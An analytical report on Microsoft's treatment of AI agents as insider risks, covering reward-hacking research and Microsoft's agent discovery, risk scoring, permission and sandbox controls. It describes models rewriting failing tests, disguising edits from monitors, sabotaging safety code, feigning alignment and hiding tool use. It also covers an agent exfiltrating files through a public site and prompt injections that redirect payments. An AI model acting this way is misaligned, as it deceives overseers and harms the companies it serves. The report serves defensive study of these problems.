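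RobotCorp's researchers took a similar approach. The British guidance lists capability, opportunity and motivation as the conditions for malicious insider behaviour. The safety case addresses the AI's capability and opportunity, and assumes that its motivation is bad. This assumption is cautious, and it means the company does not have to settle whether the model is aligned. The researchers also knew of no safety case from any provider that showed a model to be harmless to customers because it was aligned.

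The main objection is that containment gets harder as models improve. If nobody works on the models' motivations, the controls have to stop increasingly capable agents every time. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason to expect that developers will soon be unable to argue that their most capable models are incapable of causing harm.

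Useful agents also need enough authority to do damage. A company could make the expense agent very safe by never letting it pay anyone, but then a person would have to make the payments. Once the agent can pay claims, the company's safety depends partly on the model's judgement about which ones to pay. A list of permissions therefore can't satisfy Nadella's principle of independent auditability, which requires evidence of whether a system's behaviour is "aligned with the original intent".

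Setting alignment aside therefore makes sense for a company deciding what to do first with a model it has bought, but less sense as a long-term plan for the industry or for Microsoft, which both buys and develops models. Nadella calls containment a starting point and doesn't claim that it makes alignment unnecessary.

### The remarks in Sydney

Nadella returned to the subject in a conversation with Matt Comyn, the chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They recorded it on November 2, and the bank showed it at an event in Sydney on November 18, according to The Queenslander's *Aussie firms cautioned on artificial intelligence* (2026). Nadella again called for companies to keep the layer that establishes trust separate from the one that supplies intelligence, and to make every layer observable, starting with the model. According to Neely, he said that every agent and model needs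 its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does.

Nadella spoke of treating "some of these models as insider risk", which is slightly narrower than the October essay's wording about advanced models in general, though a passing phrase in a conversation may not signal a change of view. He also gave more attention to outside attackers, who can now start an attack by sending a Telegram message to a harness that runs an openly available model. He said that attacks that once took a nation state are now within anyone's reach. On AI safety, which the essay had said little about, he said that "a lot more work needs to be done".

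## The "agentic insider" argument and the evidence on reward hacking

Nadella argued for treating models as insiders because of two familiar dangers: a capable system may make a mistake, or an attacker may take control of it. Gallot's October 19 post adds a third, that the way developers train models encourages bad behaviour. This is a stronger claim, and researchers have tested parts of it.

### Gallot's argument

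The argument in "Securing the agentic insider" has four premises:

1. Developers train the most advanced models, wherever they come from, to attain results. They do not optimise them for an organisation's norms or judgement.
2. This often leads to reward hacking, so an agent may reach a goal in a way nobody intended.
3. Agents also work together, and collude, to reach their objectives.
4. All of this can happen without an attacker.

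Gallot concludes that a company should not trust an agent by default. Firoz quotes the post's wording as "frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted", where frontier models are the most advanced ones. Some coverage changed the meaning slightly. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*, omits the phrase about origin, Windows Central's headline applies the words to agents, and Riley writes that models cannot be "fully" trusted. The phrase about origin matters because it covers Microsoft's own models and those of OpenAI, in which Microsoft has invested heavily.

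The term reward hacking appears in Gallot's post itself, but not in Nadella's essay.

The conclusion was not new. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argued that people working on AI risk and people who protect organisations from their own staff could learn much from each other. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, urged the US government to adapt its insider-risk rules to AI models that might leak, sabotage or steal. Microsoft had taken a milder position in *Beware of double agents* (2025), which said "we do not blindly trust our AI Agents" and presented alignment as the other half of the solution.

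"Cannot be trusted" could mean that models often misbehave, or only that nobody can safely assume they won't. Lagonsin reported the second, weaker claim, which needs very little evidence. A bank, for example, doesn't need proof that cashiers tend to steal before it limits what a new one can do. The stronger claim depends on how often models misbehave and why. Those facts also affect how much a company should spend on controls and which ones it should buy.

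### How reward hacking works

Developers train models for agent work largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score only approximates what the developer wants, which makes reward hacking possible.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case. OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average the program scored 20% more than human players.

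The same thing can happen with ordinary programming. Suppose a coding agent has to repair the function that compares an expense claim with the hotel limit. Ten tests check the function, seven already pass, and the agent gets a point for each test that passes at the end. An honest attempt scores 10 half the time and stays at 7 otherwise, for an average of 8.5. But the agent can rewrite the three failing tests to accept the wrong answers, which scores 10 every time. Training on this score favours editing the tests, and the company gets a function that still overpays claims.

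The developer could have a monitor look for edited tests and deduct points. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives this creates. In the example, if the penalty is 5 points and the monitor catches a share *p* of the edits, editing averages 10 − 5*p* points, which is more than honest work earns whenever *p* is below 0.3. Editing therefore scores higher on average if the monitor catches one edit in five, but lower if it catches half.

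But the monitor's success rate can change during training. An agent that learns to disguise its edits, so that the monitor catches 10% of them instead of 50%, raises its average from 7.5 to 9.5. More training can therefore make the agent better at hiding what it does. Baum argues that an agent trained this way may come to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. Extra training in good behaviour may not help if the agent can tell it apart from training on tasks, because the agent can learn to follow the rules only during the good-behaviour training. Baum's analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often any of this happens. A developer with a very good monitor, or with tasks the agent can usually solve honestly, would face a much smaller problem.

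The score can also be a person's opinion. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) blames imperfect measures, such as user approval and task-completion rates, for cheating, flattery and overconfidence. Acemoglu recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined areas of work.

An expense agent at work usually isn't receiving rewards, though, because its developer has normally finished training the model before the company installs it. Gallot's second premise matters to a customer only if habits from training persist in work that looks quite different.

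### Whether the habits outlast training

Anthropic produced the best-known evidence that they can. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming exercises, then trained it on real Anthropic exercises they knew were vulnerable to those tricks. One trick was to make the program exit early with a signal that all tests had passed.

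In Anthropic's experiment, the model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. *The Cheating Machine* (Bordoloi, 2025) compares this to a student who learns that a teacher grades essays only by length and fills the page with "blah". But the model also started misbehaving elsewhere. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. A tool it wrote to detect reward hacking was only 65% as effective as one from a model that had not learned to cheat. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers involved reasoning about how to hide them and appear aligned.

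Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats but not in agent tasks. A company that tests an agent only by talking to it could therefore miss the misbehaviour. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. They attribute this to the model no longer associating cheating with being a bad actor. Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude.

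The 12% figure is weak evidence of how often a commercial model would commit sabotage, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and picked exercises where they worked. The experiment still shows that cheating on one kind of task can affect a model's behaviour on others, and that developers can weaken this effect.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined a different habit, trying to please whoever or whatever gives the score. This is hard to measure because a model that writes code in the style its grader likes may simply assume that its user likes it too. The researchers separated these two motives by training models on invented documents that taught each model that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. They then checked whose preference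 the model followed.

The researchers compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. Since the versions came from one run, training probably caused the change, rather than some other difference between models. But OpenAI's customers never used these versions, and safety training might have reduced the effect.

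A habit can also spread when nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, the equation is:

*change in the trait's average = covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward*

The covariance is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose that in 40 of 100 attempts at a task, an agent looks for a way around a refused permission. Those attempts earn 0.8 points on average and the other 60 earn 0.5, so the average across all attempts is 0.62. The covariance is 0.072, and dividing it by 0.62 gives about 0.12. If training repeats attempts in proportion to their reward, the share in which the agent looks for a way around a refusal rises by that amount in one round, from 40% to about 52%, even though the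 developer only rewarded finishing the task.

The researchers first tested the idea on a simple simulated agent. The trait did not affect the agent's reward, but it was correlated with a hidden quality that did. As the equation predicts, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. When none of the available actions showed the trait, its frequency did not change. Language models are much more complicated, and real training methods don't simply repeat attempts in proportion to reward, so the 52% is only an illustration.

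Van der Weij and colleagues (2026) develop a mathematical framework for the same problem in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They predict that, with a fixed amount of computing power, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across all of them, such as working out what earns reward. This matters for Gallot's argument because developers who want general-purpose agents train them on many kinds of task. But this is still a prediction, and it concerns the variety of tasks, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied safety training reduced misbehaviour.

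This research supports Gallot's second premise better than the first. Developers train models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and ask when they are unsure, so saying that models are trained only for results is an exaggeration. But developers can't train a model on every customer's norms. No general training could teach an expense agent that one company's finance director needs a board member's approval for travel. The company has to tell the agent, or build the rule into the accounting system.

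### How often current models cheat

Gallot wrote that training "often" leads to reward hacking, but measured rates vary widely with the test. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR found that o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks and in 0.7% on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought this was probably because models could see the whole scoring program in the first set but generally not in the second. An expense agent seldom has a scoring program to look at, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to office work, though neither test included office tasks.

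OpenAI's figures for the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 show a similar gap. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about them, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time. In a sample of conversations meant to represent real ChatGPT use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses. GPT-5's figures were 9% and 2.1%. These are not rates of reward hacking, since a model can mislead a user without gaming a score, but they show that applying a rate from a difficult test to everyday work would be misleading.

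Newer models still cheat under some conditions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. The model was told that the test measured "your ability". In all 20 games it used Stockfish, a powerful chess engine, without mentioning this in its final answer. It won 19 and drew one.

Hoang then added a file defining the model's own ability as what it could work out by itself, and the model used the engine in none of five games. Five games are too few to show that the problem was gone, since even a model that cheated 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of playing five honest games in a row. But the drop from 20 out of 20 is much too large to be luck. Hoang argues that the original instructions were ambiguous because developers train these models to use tools. That is a reasonable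 defence of using the engine, but it doesn't explain why the model didn't disclose it. Companies may be able to prevent some of this behaviour with very little effort by writing down what counts as acceptable.

Developers also seem to be making progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 6, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, Gallot's "often" may soon be out of date. But even a low rate can matter when an agent does a lot of work. An agent that processes 10,000 claims a month and mishandles one in 1,000 will mishandle about ten a month.

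### Whether agents collude

"Collude" usually means to cooperate secretly against someone else's interests. Companies often want agents to cooperate, as when one agent reads receipts and another checks them against the travel policy. Gallot's third premise therefore needs evidence that agents cooperate in ways their owners would object to.

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case, since hundreds of agents joined in after reading other agents' messages. Acemoglu attributes their behaviour to peer influence. Newsroom America reported a similar effect in an experiment by Harvard-affiliated researchers, in which 94% of AI coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague get away with a shortcut, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only legitimate work. The report came from an automated newsroom, so the figures deserve some caution. The experiment also seems to be about imitation,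 since an agent can copy a colleague's shortcut without any agreement between them.

Agents can jointly harm others' interests without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices but had no instructions to cooperate, and they still settled on prices above the competitive level. The experiment is closer to ordinary business than a hacking test is, but it used a simplified market and models that are now old.

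These results show that agents can collude or spread bad habits without an attacker, but they don't support Gallot's claim that agents "will" do so. A single expense agent with no access to other agents' work can't collude, while agents that share a folder or a ticketing system have more opportunity. A company can reduce the risk by limiting where agents can leave messages for each other and removing rejected shortcuts from the records agents read.

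### What causes harm in office work

The tests above mostly involved programming, games or deliberately difficult situations. Office work gives an agent fewer chances to game a score, and most office tasks can be completed honestly. Agents in commercial products also keep their safeguards. These are good reasons to expect much less reward hacking at a typical company than in a laboratory.

Agents doing office work can still pursue a goal too eagerly. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* describes an agent on an employee's computer that was given a simple instruction to move some files. It downloaded a compression tool from a public repository instead of using the approved software. In another run, when it could not send the files through the messaging app Telegram, it uploaded them to a public file-sharing site and returned a link. The agent used the employee's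 credentials, so the security system detected nothing unusual.

This wasn't reward hacking in the strict sense, because the agent did what the user wanted. The problem was how it did it. Training that rewards finishing tasks may well encourage such persistence, but a person in a hurry might have done the same, and the agent may simply not have known the company's rules. It helps to separate the possible causes, because they call for different remedies:

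| Cause | What the expense agent might do | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Approve doubtful claims because its training rewarded closing them | Check a sample of claims against the original receipts |
| Plain error | Read a hotel bill in yen as one in dollars | Payment limits and automatic currency checks |
| Overreach | Send receipts through a public website when email fails | Block unapproved sites and software |
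| Prompt injection | Follow hidden text in a receipt that changes the bank account for payment | Require separate approval for changes to bank details |

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a way to attack Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. PECB's *The Insider You Never Hired* calls it the first publicly documented attack on an AI agent that needed no click from the user. Even if the user never opened the email, Copilot could retrieve it when answering a later question and follow its hidden instructions to send out private data. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected.

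No complete defence exists. The security engineer Eric Rescorla, writing as ekr (2026), warned in a working draft that any third-party input can make an AI system behave unreliably. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argued that the current design of language models cannot resolve the problem. An expense agent is especially exposed because its job is to read documents from hotels, restaurants and other outsiders.

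*The Frontier Models Were Doing Their Jobs*, from the security vendor Obsidian Security, explains the summer's laboratory incidents more simply, as the result of misconfigured access rather than a failure of alignment. That is partly right, but it leaves out the recklessness Anthropic later found in its models and the way OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox. In those cases, excess access made the harm possible, and the models' behaviour helped cause it.

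There seems to be no public count of workplace agent incidents by cause, so any ranking is a guess. Error and overreach, combined with too much access, have probably caused more harm so far than reward hacking. The Replit agent that deleted a live database is a typical example, although nobody outside the company can be sure why it ignored its instructions. Prompt injection may become the greatest danger to agents that read outside material, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. Prompt injection doesn't fit Gallot's point that agents can cause harm without an attacker, but it supports the conclusion that companies shouldn't trust agents by default.

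Companies can also cause reward hacking themselves. If a company rates expense agents by how many claims they close in a day, and keeps adjusting their instructions to improve that number, it may end up with agents that approve almost anything. Their behaviour could look normal from the first day, so a security system that looks for sudden changes would have little to detect.

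## How Microsoft finds agents and scores their risk

Microsoft's tools have to find an agent before they can score its risk. Developers and other technically confident employees often install coding agents without asking the IT department, according to Digital Matters' *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (2026), and administrators can't restrict agents they don't know about.

### Finding the agents

The October launch added 35 types of local agent, which run on an employee's own computer, to the 25 that Microsoft could already recognise. A type is a product, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or GitHub Copilot, so a single type may account for thousands of installations. Local discovery began with OpenClaw, an openly available agent, when Agent 365 went on general release in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). By the middle of the year it covered more than 20 types.

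Microsoft's totals vary slightly. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026), published ten days after the launch, gives "more than 50" supported agents and MCP servers. By mid-November, the company reported more than 60 agents. The lower figure may leave out products whose support was still in preview.

Defender for Endpoint, which watches individual machines for attacks, finds agents on employees' computers. Once a company connects a machine to it, Defender recognises supported agents by their activity. Microsoft doesn't list the exact signals Defender uses, but they probably include the running program, since the inventory records each agent's name, version, maker and process, along with the device and the user's account.

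The inventory also shows some of the settings that affect how much harm an agent could do. One is whether the agent acts without asking the user first, which Microsoft calls "auto-approve". Another is which MCP servers the agent can use. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. If someone in the finance department installs a coding agent, turns on auto-approve and connects it to the accounting system through an MCP server, the agent can change the accounts without asking anyone. An administrator could learn this from the inventory.

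Defender can then trace what the agent could reach. In the queries that Microsoft publishes for administrators, the path runs from the agent to its laptop, then to the accounts with credentials there, and then to files or servers with sensitive contents. If an IT administrator once signed in to the finance laptop and left credentials behind, the path could lead to far more than the finance employee can open.

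Each inventory entry represents one combination of a user, a device and an agent type. In Microsoft's example, Claude Code running in 15 project folders on one laptop appears as a single agent. This keeps the list short, but if the risk score uses the same unit, one bad session could be hard to pick out from 14 ordinary ones.

Network traffic can also reveal agents. Microsoft announced in March that Entra Internet Access, a product that a company's internet connections can pass through, would identify AI applications the company didn't know about. This can reveal agents missing from Defender's list, because most agents have to contact a model in a data centre. Microsoft's network-level discovery of local agents was still in preview in late November.

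Agents in the cloud are easier to find if the company knows which platforms they are on. Defender lists those that employees build with Microsoft's tools, Copilot Studio and Foundry. It can also list agents from Amazon Bedrock, Google Gemini, Google Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude once an administrator connects those platforms to Agent 365, according to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026). That feature is also in preview.

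Each method has gaps:

- Machines outside Defender: An employee's personal laptop won't appear unless the company has connected it. In June, Microsoft also required its own antivirus to be in active mode, which would exclude many companies that rely on another vendor's, and it didn't support the separate clouds it runs for some governments.
- Unlisted agents: Someone who writes a 50-line script that sends files to a model has made an agent, but Defender has no product name to match.
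- Local models: An agent that runs its model on the same computer doesn't need to contact an AI provider, so the network tool may have nothing to notice.
- Unconnected platforms: A team that builds an agent on a cloud service nobody has linked to Agent 365 stays out of the inventory.

In June, the analyst Miller (2026) wrote in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* that the product would help protect "a narrow but important range" of agents. The list of agents it covers has more than doubled since then, so "narrow" is probably too harsh now. Companies are most likely to have the most popular products, but an employee who wants to avoid detection can still choose an obscure one.

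### Giving an agent its own identity

Once a company has found an agent, Entra Agent ID can give it an identity separate from its user's. The agent gets an entry in a registry and, if the company names one, a human sponsor who is responsible for it. According to Microsoft, administrators can give the agent access that expires after a set time, and can restrict the websites it visits and the files it uploads or downloads.

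Riley reported that Microsoft plans to do this even for unknown agents that its sensors detect. A company could then log or refuse an agent's actions before anyone has identified it. But the company would still not know the agent's purpose, which makes it hard to judge whether the agent is misbehaving.

Agent identity was less advanced in November than the October announcement might suggest. Discovery covered more than 60 agents, but Agent ID for local agents was in preview and initially supported only two, Claude Code and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot.

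An identity also doesn't restrict an agent's access by itself. Microsoft warns that if a company has no Conditional Access policy for its agents, Entra grants all their access requests. Some agents have both an agent identity and their own user account. Entra treats the two as separate, so a policy for one doesn't cover the other.

A local agent that uses its user's account is difficult to judge. Suppose a payroll clerk uses an agent to tidy up a spreadsheet. The clerk opens salary files every day, so the sign-in system detects nothing unusual when the agent opens them too. But if the agent opens 400 files in a minute, the system may wrongly flag the clerk's account as stolen.

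Defender can connect activity on the laptop to a particular program. But when the agent requests data from a cloud service, the service may be able to identify only the clerk's account. Entra's risk detections for agents don't solve this problem, because they cover only agents that use Agent ID.

### What goes into the score

According to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), Dynamic Agent Risk uses six kinds of signal: identity, data, endpoint (a device such as a laptop), cloud, network and runtime (what an agent does while it is running). For the expense agent, these signals might include a sign-in at 3 a.m., a request for salary data, a new program on the laptop or a connection to an unfamiliar website.

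Microsoft has not published the formula that combines these signals, the thresholds at which an agent loses access, or the score's error rates. It says the score updates continuously but doesn't give an interval.

The best available guide is an older system, Entra's risk detection for agents, which Microsoft had documented by May 2026. Entra works out a baseline of each agent's normal activity, then looks for departures from it. It also uses information from administrators and Microsoft's research on attackers. The table lists its six detections, each with an invented example of how it could flag a harmless expense agent.

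| Detection | What sets it off | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent tries to use something it doesn't usually use | The company has moved its travel policy to a new site |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Employees all submit their claims at the end of the month |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to open something it has no permission for | An employee sends it a link to a restricted folder |
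| Sign-in by risky user | The agent acts for a user whose account is under suspicion | The employee is abroad and signed in from a hotel |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised | The administrator picked the wrong agent |
| Threat intelligence | The agent's activity matches a known attack pattern | The company's security team is running a test |

In May, all six detections were "offline", meaning Entra calculated them after a sign-in rather than during it. That is fast enough to catch an agent that copies files for a week, but probably not to stop a sudden deletion like the Replit agent's. Dynamic Agent Risk may well be faster, especially if it uses runtime signals from the device.

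Administrators can see risk information in Entra and the Defender portal. Entra's Risky Agents report gives each flagged agent's risk level, and Entra keeps the underlying detections for up to 90 days. Microsoft says the Defender portal's AI Assets page has one tab for cloud agents and another for local ones. A company with only Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 can see which local agents it has, but needs Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 to see their risk levels. Agent 365 shares its registry of local agents with Defender and Intune, Microsoft's device management product, so that different teams work from the same list. It's unclear whether the risk levels in Entra and Defender will be the same number as Dynamic Agent Risk or will only contribute to it.

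### Unusual behaviour and unintended behaviour

Microsoft says Dynamic Agent Risk responds when an agent drifts from what people intended. Two of Entra's six detections, unfamiliar resource access and the sign-in spike, respond when an agent drifts from what it usually does. An agent often does both at once, as when the expense agent starts opening payroll records.

An agent can behave unusually without doing anything wrong. If a manager asks the expense agent to prepare next year's travel budget, it will open files it has never used before. An agent that has overpaid claims since its first day, however, matches its own baseline. Entra's baseline also covers activity in the sign-in system, so an agent that pays forged claims would look normal as long as it signed in at the usual rate and used the usual resources.

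New agents are also a problem because they have no past behaviour to compare with. An agent that accesses one more folder each week might shift its baseline. How likely this is depends on how much history Entra uses, which Microsoft doesn't document.

To detect drift from intent, the software needs a record of what the person wanted, which Defender may be able to supply. On Windows, Defender's runtime protection inspects users' prompts, agents' requests to use tools and the tools' responses, for agents whose makers provide a way to do so. If an employee wrote "process this receipt" and the agent then asked to open the salary list, software could detect the mismatch. However, Microsoft presents runtime protection as a defence against prompt injection, and in describing the risk score it mentions only runtime signals in general.

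Prompts also don't fully record what a user wants. An employee who writes "sort out my Berlin trip" might want the agent to claim a hotel expense, change a flight or email a client. The employee probably hasn't thought about whether the agent may open a colleague's calendar. Someone has to decide how much freedom a vague request gives the agent, and a risk score can only reflect that decision. Gallot hopes access to agents' reasoning will eventually help.

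### Why most alerts could be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false positives if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company runs 500 agents for 20 working days, which makes 10,000 agent-days. On 10 of those agent-days, an agent does something truly risky. The detector catches 95% of the risky days and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
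- false alerts: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ 109.4 = about 9%

The company gets about 109 alerts in the month, and about 100 of them concern agents that did nothing wrong. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the security team spends about 27 hours checking them all. The detector works fairly well, missing a risky day only about once every two months. Most of its alerts are false because there are far more harmless days than risky ones.

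Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most:

| Assumption changed | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| The detector catches every risky day | 10 | 99.9 | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless days, not 1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Risky days are ten times as common | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Two independent detectors must agree | 9 | 1 | 90% |

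Catching the last few risky days barely changes the result, while cutting false alarms changes it a lot. The last row is the best argument for a score that combines six kinds of signal, but it assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent, and errors in real signals are often related. An expense agent that starts work on the travel budget may open unfamiliar files, sign in more often and run into folders it can't open, which would cause three false alarms on the same harmless day.

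The number of false alarms also grows with the number of agents. Organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by mid-November, according to Microsoft (2026). If a tenth of them were active on a given day, a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 50,000 false alarms that day across all customers.

If a company wants the software to respond automatically, the harm each response could do matters as much as the detector's accuracy. In the first example, there are about 10.5 false alerts for every real one. Acting on every alert is therefore worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in a real case is more than about 10.5 times the harm of interrupting a harmless agent. Blocking the expense agent's payments for an hour easily meets that condition, since most claims can wait, but shutting down an agent halfway through the monthly payroll might not. It makes sense to automate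 mild, reversible restrictions first and to require stronger evidence, or a person's decision, before drastic ones.

Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* rates the effect of automatic blocking on users as low, because "legitimate agents are unaffected". PowerDMARC, an email security vendor, also calls such blocking precise. Legitimate agents would be unaffected only if the detector never rated a harmless one risky enough to block. Microsoft evidently expects some mistakes, because its Risky Agents report has a "Confirm safe" option for marking false positives. Microsoft's policy template blocks only agents with a high risk level. False alarms should be rarer among these than among alerts in general, but customers can't tell how much rarer without published error rates.

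The "Confirm safe" option also carries a risk, because it sets Entra to avoid flagging similar activity in future. An administrator who has checked five false alarms that day may confirm the sixth without looking. If that alert was real, Entra may not flag the same behaviour next time. The report's "Dismiss risk" option is safer in doubtful cases, because it clears the alert but lets Entra keep flagging the behaviour.

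A company can measure some of this itself. Defender's protection against prompt injection has an audit mode, which lets administrators check how accurate the detections are before they allow it to block anything. Checking the risk score the same way for a month would give a company a fair idea of how often the score raises false alarms.

Missed cases are harder to count because nobody gets an alert about them. The company would have to stage some, perhaps by telling a test copy of the expense agent to open a dummy salary file. It would need many tests. If the score rose in 19 of 20 tests, the measured detection rate would be 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

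## How an agent's permissions shrink as its risk rises

Dynamic Conditional Access uses an agent's risk score to decide what the agent may still do. Microsoft combines this with two other limits. Dynamic Permissions grants access for one task at a time, and the Microsoft Execution Container restricts what an agent can reach from the computer it runs on.

Microsoft changes an agent's access during a task because the agent can start well and then go wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026). It may read something an attacker wrote or move beyond its assignment, and the access it needed at the start may then be too much.

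| Mechanism | What it limits | When the limit changes | Example for an agent that handles invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Permissions | Which permissions the agent holds | When a task starts, changes or ends | It can read October's invoices until the job is done |
| Dynamic Conditional Access | Whether the agent can still use those permissions | When its risk score changes | It can no longer edit supplier records |
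| Microsoft Execution Container | Which files and network addresses the agent can reach from its computer | When a developer or administrator edits the policy | It can contact the accounting system but not a file-sharing site |

### Access for one task

*How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) explains that under Dynamic Permissions, an agent starts with no authority or the minimum necessary. The agent then receives permissions for an approved task and loses them when the task ends. Access can also shrink if the task changes, according to *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access* (Nair, 2026).

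Company policy and the employee's own rights both cap what the agent can get. In effect:

*agent's access = what the task needs ∩ what company policy allows ∩ what the employee may do*

The symbol ∩ means overlap, so the agent gets a permission only if all three conditions allow it. For example, if company policy bars agents from approving payments, a finance manager's agent can't approve them, even if the manager can.

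The hard part is working out which permissions a task needs. "Reconcile the October invoices" doesn't specify any files or systems, so someone has to translate it into a list of permissions. If the list is too short, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more, and if it is too long, the agent will have the excess access that Dynamic Permissions was supposed to remove. The list is fairly easy to write in advance for a routine monthly job, but much harder for a vague or unusual request.

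### The sandbox in Windows

Microsoft made its Execution Containers generally available on October 7, 2026, twelve days before the launch, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026). A developer or administrator lists the files, network addresses, processes and user-interface features an agent may use, and the container enforces the list while the agent runs. The container can hold the whole agent or only part of it, such as a plugin or the code the model writes.

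Microsoft's post *Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the website's code and read the live server's settings, but not edit them. Without a sandbox, the agent might break the site by editing the settings to finish faster. The sandbox should block any such edit. Microsoft's principle is that an agent "cannot be its own security authority", so both the policy and the monitoring stay outside the agent's control.

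That depends on the agent staying inside the container. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July, and a flaw in Microsoft's container could let another agent escape too. CodeReport Global cautions that the descriptions of what the container enforces are Microsoft's own product claims.

*Los contenedores de Microsoft para agentes de IA suenan bien* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) points out that a container doesn't fix an agent's intentions, so an invoice agent could still pay the wrong supplier while running inside one.

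Microsoft plans two related features for Windows. One will help Entra distinguish an agent's activity from its user's, so a company can restrict the agent while the employee keeps working. This would help in the payroll clerk's case, where the agent uses the clerk's own account. The other will let IT staff manage the containers through Agent 365.

### One day with an invoice agent

Suppose a company has an agent that reconciles invoices. It compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, so that the company pays only for what it ordered and received. The company, times and thresholds are invented, but Microsoft describes the restrictions.

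At 9:00, a clerk gives the agent a routine job, reconciling 200 invoices. Administrators approved this type of task when they set up the agent, so Dynamic Permissions grants access without further approval. The agent can read the invoices, orders and delivery records, mark invoices as matched, and draft payments for a person to approve. It can also edit supplier records, because suppliers often change their addresses. The access expires at 5:00 or when the job ends.

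**At 11:10**, after matching 120 invoices, the agent opens one containing a hidden instruction to update suppliers' bank details. It changes one supplier's account number and begins opening the records of 30 others. Dynamic Agent Risk raises the agent's score because the agent seldom uses these records.

At 11:12, after the first change to a bank account has gone through, the agent's risk score crosses the first threshold. Dynamic Conditional Access then limits the agent to read-only access, following a policy that administrators wrote months earlier. The agent can still compare invoices but can't mark them as matched.

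**11:20, human approval.** The agent tries to change a second account by another route, and its risk score rises again. The policy now requires approval for any change to bank details, so the system sends the request to the finance manager, who must verify their identity before answering. The manager phones the supplier at the number on an old contract, learns that the new account isn't the supplier's, and refuses the request.

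**11:35, isolation.** The agent tries to contact an unfamiliar website. Its risk score reaches the top threshold, and the system cuts it off from everything else, again without waiting for a person. Guardian Agents could also be investigating by this point.

At 1:00, a security analyst reviews the logs, finds the hidden text and restores the first supplier's account number. The analyst also checks every payment the agent drafted that morning, and the clerk sets the forged invoice aside.

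At 3:00, an administrator clears the agent's risk flag, and the clerk starts a new task for the remaining 79 invoices. The new task's permissions exclude supplier records. This is partly a guess about how a company would restore access, but granting new permissions seems safer than restoring the old ones, which were too broad.

People made most of the important decisions before the day began, when they chose the permissions and thresholds. Software applied each restriction, and a person decided only whether to approve the requested account change and whether the agent could return to work. The agent did some damage before its score rose. A rule that agents can never edit bank details would have prevented all of it.

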